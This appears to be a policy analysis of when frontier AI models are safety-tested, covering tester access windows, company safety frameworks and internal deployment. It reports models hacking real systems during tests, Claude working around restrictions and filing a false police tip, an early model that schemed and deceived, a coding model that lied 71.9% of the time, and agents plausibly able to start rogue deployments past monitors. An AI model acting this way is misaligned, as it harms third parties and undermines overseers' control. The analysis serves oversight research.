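That is close to a tie. If the chance of danger is 10%, the long test wins by 5.3 to 3.1. If it is 1%, the short test wins by 8.41 to 6.83. The detection rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous capabilities a fourth week of testing uncovers. But with any numbers like these, a uniform 20 days will be too long for a minor update and may be too short for a model that can do something new. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving testers the lowest level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, and deeper access for big jumps in capability.

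Developers can make up for some of the lost time by letting testers see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, so that testers need fewer repeats to get a stable estimate. Background information can also speed up testing, though a tester with five days has little time to read it. Neither fully makes up for the lost time. Testers who can only send the model questions will also miss a flaw that shows up only in its internal workings, however many weeks they have.

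### GPT-6.2 Astra and two outside testers

OpenAI's release of 17 November 2026 is unusually well documented, because both SecureBio's report and the coverage of AISI's tests give exact dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | SecureBio receives updated launch candidates |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version |
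| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model and its system card |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio's preliminary findings led OpenAI to update GPT-6.2 Astra. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model refuses to help someone get a dangerous DNA order past suppliers' screening. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also uses separate filters, called classifiers, to block them. With the filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. The updated version that OpenAI supplied after SecureBio reported this refused all of them.

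The filters would have blocked these requests for ordinary users anyway, and every version with its full safeguards refused them. The second layer still matters, because an attacker may get past the filters and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

SecureBio found this in only five days. It had run the same test on earlier models, so it knew at once that 2.1% was odd. Short windows suit testers who repeat an established test and look for a change, but they suit work like Apollo's much less. SecureBio's schedule also eased the problem of changing versions, because the team began early and then received the launch candidates with a week left to test them.

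*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of AISI's hacking tests on its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into an earlier range, The Last Ones, but it left none in the new one and used stronger defences. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

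AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), because the models can probably do more than this range demanded.

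AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a Friday and OpenAI launched it the following Tuesday, with one working day in between. It is unclear when OpenAI received the results. The company told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version and that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help. This suggests that OpenAI knew the results in time but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten the safeguards. Its system card rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and AISI's results supported a rating that OpenAI had already reached.

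If OpenAI did have the results by 17 November, they were published two weeks late. It would not be clear that OpenAI had overridden a finding, because AISI tested the model without the safeguards that OpenAI released it with.

The timing is worse for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card is dated 3 September. AISI published its results 89 days later. It is unclear when AISI ran the tests, but it built its harder ranges after reporting on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the one used here took five months to design, build and secure. If work began after that report, the range was not ready before September. AISI therefore probably tested GPT-6 Astra on it after the launch, in which case the finding came after the decision to release.

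OpenAI still had some test results before the launch. It had written that its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and SecurityWeek reported that the company said the rating required additional safeguards before release. AISI had also run other tests on GPT-6 Astra in time for the system card, which has sections on the institute's alignment and monitoring evaluations. On 28 September AISI also reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew this before the launch.

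In the November tests, AISI must have run many of the twelve attempts at once to fit them into four days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours, according to Constantin, so twelve in a row would take more than a week. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, twelve in a row would take about three weeks.

### Access by permission

In July 2026, some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Some also said they often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Many testers can't run a dozen attempts at once, and if they spend several days of a seven-day window waiting for the limit to reset, they have little time left to test.

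Money also limits outside testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

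That reply doesn't address the shortage of time. OpenAI had answered that complaint more directly in 2025, when the Financial Times reported on o3. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that do the same work faster. Automation helps with repeated tests and standard benchmarks, but it helps less with tests that somebody still has to invent, the kind Apollo ran out of time for.

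Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both the short windows and the usage limits to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR, for example, has received free model access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A tester who complains too loudly about a three-day window may worry about being refused access next time. The people best placed to say a launch should wait therefore need the launching company's goodwill, though this doesn't prove that any tester has softened a finding.

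Companies also have some control over what testers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers work under confidentiality agreements before a release and need approval to publish their findings. OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system cards. Anthropic and xAI let testers publish after a review in which the company may remove passages. Google DeepMind doesn't name its testers, and its own staff write up the results.

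OpenAI's testers may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. That rule protects their independence, but it also gives them a reason to wait until their results can no longer affect the launch.

Testing during training, which Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn favours, would give testers more time, but they would need the company's permission even earlier.

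Outside testers don't need permission to test a downloadable model once its weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that way on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later, by which time nobody could recall the downloaded copies. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

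## Company pledges to hold back a model until it passes tests

Many large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules about when a bad test result should stop one of their own releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more have since made the same promise.

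Under a framework, the company should name a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It should then test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company should hold it back until a stated safeguard is ready, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons or better protection against theft of the weights.

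OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

METR reviewed twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a stated timing for tests in nine. xAI's framework has a condition for halting deployment but no stated timing for tests. A company that promises to stop after a bad result but sets no date for testing can test late without breaking its promise.

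### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, had developed the idea with METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes one aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company has a strong reason to build a safeguard quickly if it is not allowed to train its next model without it.

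Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

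Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In force from | Main change to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A reasoned case replaces fixed tests; the test interval grows from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
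| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pledge to delay survives only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it may also pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
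| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between required tests after missing a deadline. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It argued that the short interval had led teams to test often rather than well. That is a fair reason, but the late round counted as a breach only because the policy had set a specific limit.

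The change in version 2.1 drew attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the company had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board has to approve any change.

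The pledge worked for Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen both questions and answers, without waiting for a firm answer. But Anthropic could build these safeguards at what it later called a reasonable cost. It had not yet had to apply the pledge to a model whose required safeguards it could not build.

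### What version 3.0 removed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined at the time as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first.
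- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If even one close competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

The new version introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals. One was for Anthropic to get better at finding ways around its own weapons classifiers than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing the target would not have stopped any release.

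Anthropic also promised Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. These reports don't have to accompany a release, but for a significantly more capable model, Anthropic publishes a separate discussion, for example in the system card.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to account. They need approval from both only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

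Anthropic must seek outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public report. It has a week after informing the board to send the report to a reviewer, and it asks for comments within 30 days. The review could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and the chief executive would have approved the report even earlier. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board finishes its own, but under the schedule it promises, a reviewer's objection could easily arrive after the decision.

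### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. These studies therefore finish too late to inform decisions about the newest model.

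Anthropic also doubted that it could build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. A company that promised to wait for that protection could have to stop indefinitely.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and the pause is long, and much weaker for a pause of a few weeks.

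Karnofsky had a different objection, about the tests themselves. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

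If Karnofsky is right about the pressure on companies not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, a stricter rule can hold back fewer dangerous models than a looser one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule makes a company wait every time it declares a crossing, and that the company therefore declares only four crossings in ten. It then holds back 40% of the dangerous models. Under a looser rule, it might declare nine in ten and wait in half of those cases, which would hold back 45%. The argument depends on how often a company waits when no rule forces it to.

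Critics doubt that a company will often hold back a model as pledged. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz says many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

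Anthropic says it could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, and chose to admit the problem instead. That was more honest. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest, which is where outsiders most needed the pledge.

### What Anthropic did without the pledge

Anthropic has since stated more clearly that it can still choose to wait. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" outside the two situations as well.

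Anthropic has also redefined two of the thresholds. To meet the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, a model previously had to help a team significantly. Now it has to replace a specialist of a kind that numbers perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The required damage fell from far worse than COVID-19 to at least comparable with it. The company changed the threshold for automated AI research twice in four months and admits that it has been hard to define, but decided in November 2026 that the threshold had been met, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

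That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company found the problem before launch and delayed, although neither of the two promises to delay seems to have required it to.

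Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks, but reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson writes that it was the release of its latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that it was the training of its next-generation model, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a training delay. The release pause and the training delay are probably separate decisions.

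Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking may also have led investors to buy. The rise is some evidence that a short pause need not be commercially ruinous, but little evidence about a long one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

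### xAI's limit on lying

Gallagher describes three releases by other companies in which a framework seems to have failed to work as a safety check. xAI's framework had the clearest rule, which barred deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI replaced a draft made up largely of placeholders with a fuller version that contained this rule.

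A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own. A coding agent that lies about whether its software passed a security check could do real damage, so the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. But xAI had left itself room for exceptions by describing its thresholds and procedures, in a passage that METR quotes, as ones that it "may utilize".

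This is most likely an overridden finding. xAI defended the release by arguing about which models the limit covered, which suggests that it knew the model's score, though Gallagher does not say when xAI got the result. Even if xAI was right about the coding exemption, the result did not stop the release.

The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying, because Gallagher also places it just under the limit. Chance could account for a margin that small, but not for the gap between 71.9% and the limit. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, the standard error at 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 49% hardly differs from one of 51%.

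### GPT-5.3-Codex and a test that OpenAI lacked

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI assigned the rating before the release and wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. The dispute is about which safeguards the rating required.

According to Gallagher, the framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged later in the same report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

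OpenAI wrote in its framework that a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The sentences METR quotes from the framework don't settle whether a filter against criminal hackers is enough. It might be if the associated risk is misuse by people, but not if the risk includes the model hacking somebody without instructions.

OpenAI at least partly overrode a finding if the critics are right. If OpenAI is right, an evaluation was missing, because the company said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. The requirement for misalignment safeguards would then have depended on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably test for, so a model could have that ability without triggering the requirement.

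OpenAI could have avoided the problem by requiring the safeguards until it could show that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic did roughly this when it had doubts about Claude Opus 4.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and an older model's tests

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

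The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these showed the launch was safe.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, so users had access to it for a week while Google pointed to its predecessor's tests. This is plausible but unproven, because extra computation can also raise a score without a new model, as OpenAI's Pro versions show.

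Google's promise, as quoted, depends on how much performance improves, so it should not matter which underlying model was used. A jump of more than 50 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 is a good reason to check whether a model can help make weapons, even though the benchmark does not measure that.

On the day of the launch, the evaluation appeared to be missing. If Google's second reply is accurate, the company had unpublished results. It may have published them a week later in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only if the two products shared a model and the card covered the version in Deep Think. In that case, the evaluation was published late rather than missing.

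### Which parts of the gates held

xAI's fixed number did not stop a release, but it made the failure easy to see. Anyone can compare 71.9 with 50. Checking whether Google's update was a "material increase", or whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient, takes a long argument about wording. A number needs an equally clear statement of which models it covers, or the company can move the dispute there.

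Naming the decision-makers has helped less than one might expect. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are clearly accountable for a decision, but both work for the company that loses money by waiting. The November pause shows that such people sometimes wait, but the current policy would also have allowed them not to.

Outside checking was the weakest part, because no independent body could settle any of the three disputes before the release. One outside tester, Apollo Research, did object early to Claude Opus 4. A reader's comment under Lovely's article quotes Apollo as advising against deploying an early snapshot because it schemed and deceived so often, and criticises Anthropic for not asking Apollo to test the final version.

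Gallagher would also have outsiders write the rules, and points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to write good technical standards. An outside body could avoid part of that problem by judging only whether a company had followed its own rule.

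Such a referee would be of little use if the company could change the rule first. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Laws that make frameworks binding may not help much either. Gallagher objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, vaguer document to comply with California's law. A company could make its pledge harder to escape by applying any weaker version only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change. It could still correct a bad rule, but the correction wouldn't let it release a model that had just failed a test.

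## Use inside the company before release tests

The delays counted so far are all measured to the public release. By then the company has usually been using the model internally for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A test that finished the day before the announcement would have been in time for customers but at least six weeks late for the company's own use.

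METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can do damage before it has any customers, for example if it breaks into someone else's computers or thieves copy its weights. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens take precautions from the first experiment for much the same reason.

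### Why internal use is hard to undo

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It can be hard to reverse fully. The company can switch the model off without disrupting customers, but that doesn't recover stolen weights or undo a break-in, and someone still has to find and check the code the model wrote.

In the worked example at the start, withdrawing an online model avoided 40% of the harm. Withdrawal may avoid almost none of the harm from theft or a break-in, even though the model never left the company's computers. The break-even cost of waiting then rises from 3.2 to 5.3, the same as for downloadable weights.

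Internal use is also extensive. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Presumably some of that code goes into the systems that train and monitor the next model.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that known or context-dependent misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. The report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic already treats the start of internal use as a decision that needs a check. The report also describes monitoring of internal use. Some of this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it checks a model's actions afterwards, so it can limit the damage from an action but can't prevent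 the action.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was still testing their safety. Axios reported that the models carried out the breach autonomously. A rule requiring OpenAI to finish its tests before release would not have prevented the breach, which happened during the tests.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that, in a similar case, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

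Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This suggests that Mythos 5 was not simply mistaking the real systems for part of a simulation.

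On 9 October 2026 Anthropic gave a broader account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

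In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Haiku 4.5 was not an untested new model, having been on sale since the previous October, but the case shows how slowly a company can notice what its models do. With the same delay, Anthropic could have announced Mythos Preview before learning of a mistake the model made on its first day of internal use.

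Anthropic has since tried to shorten that delay. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a human. This improves on reading logs later, provided the classifier recognises the attempt.

METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Bot Mutiny also covers METR's later work at Anthropic in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

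### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants models tested during training. The Hugging Face breach is the strongest argument for this because, by Apollo's account, it happened long before there was a final checkpoint to test. Testing several checkpoints could show roughly when a dangerous ability or habit first appears. The company could then still change the training, and keep the model away from staff and the internet until it had done so.

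Early checkpoints are poor evidence about the finished model. A model that shows no dangerous abilities in the second week of training may acquire them by the tenth. An early checkpoint may also fail a hacking test because it follows instructions badly, a problem that later training fixes.

Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent rounds have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The company would have to investigate each alarm, or would learn to ignore them. More rounds also need more computing time, and Axios reported in July that soaring computing costs were already putting financial pressure on the people who test models.

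Testing earlier also doesn't help if the tests are too easy. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

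### METR's assessment of four companies

Outside testers can also assess a whole company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used the models internally. METR studied what the models could do, whether they were aligned with their developers' intentions, and how well the companies monitored them.

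METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The words "plausibly" and "minimal" limit the claim, and having the ability and motive to start such a deployment is different from having done it. Still, staff were already using these models, and a release-day test would have missed any that the companies never released.

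Unlike a release-day test, a regular assessment doesn't hold up a launch, so testers can take longer and the company has less reason to hurry them. But the company can start using a new model the day after an assessment ends. If assessments are six months apart and new models arrive at random times, a model will be in use for an average of three months before the next assessment begins.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes the exercise as the first cross-company assessment of internal-deployment risk. All four companies took part voluntarily, so a second assessment on the same terms would depend on the companies agreeing to it.

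### METR's check on Anthropic's August judgement

In August 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up its research. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was less confident in this judgment than before, as SiliconANGLE reported.

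The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

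| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that METR's review considers |
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 12 August – 29 October | METR staff work at Anthropic |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its own assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It published the review 113 days after 15 July, too late to affect the first months of the models' use.

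METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

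Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR did not prove Anthropic's August judgement wrong. METR's criticism of the wording is stronger, because Anthropic knew how close the estimate was to 2 and left that out of the public version.

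The finding was therefore late for outsiders but contained little that Anthropic didn't already know. Anthropic said it based its November decision on the company's overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the decision wasn't simply an admission that METR was right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From public releases alone, one could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

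Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

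This was the second such disagreement in a year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Both reviews came out more than two months after the company published its own conclusion.

### Reports on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a report at release and also to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same wording.

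A quarterly report can easily miss a period of internal use. If a company uses a model internally for six weeks before release, and the start date is unrelated to the reporting schedule, the chance that a reporting date falls within those weeks is 6/13, or about 46%, so the model would probably be public before the next report was due. The law also doesn't require the company to wait for anyone to read a report before it starts using the model.

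Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a report arguing why this is safe. They also note that the law leaves developers significant discretion about what to include.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm the accuracy of such a report without access to the models and the systems around them, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That may be right about outright falsehoods, but an accurate statement can also mislead. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarized its central estimate, but a regulator who read only that sentence would have missed how close the call was.

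### A wait before the next model

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a rule that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The rule would be part of legislation that would also require outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies.

The reason to wait before this use, and not after it has begun, is that researchers may quickly come to depend on the model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. The estimate has three steps:

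- Progress depends on better software and on more computing power for training. If software alone doubles the overall pace, software must improve roughly two to three times as fast as before.
- Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
- Each new idea is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

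Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If the result is even half right, a company that switched off its best internal model in the third month would lose a great deal of research, so its managers would switch it off only after a very alarming test result.

METR's assessment gives some idea of whether 60 to 90 days is long enough. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the assessment did, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days to act on the findings. But METR was studying a whole company's research, and a test of one model could be quicker.

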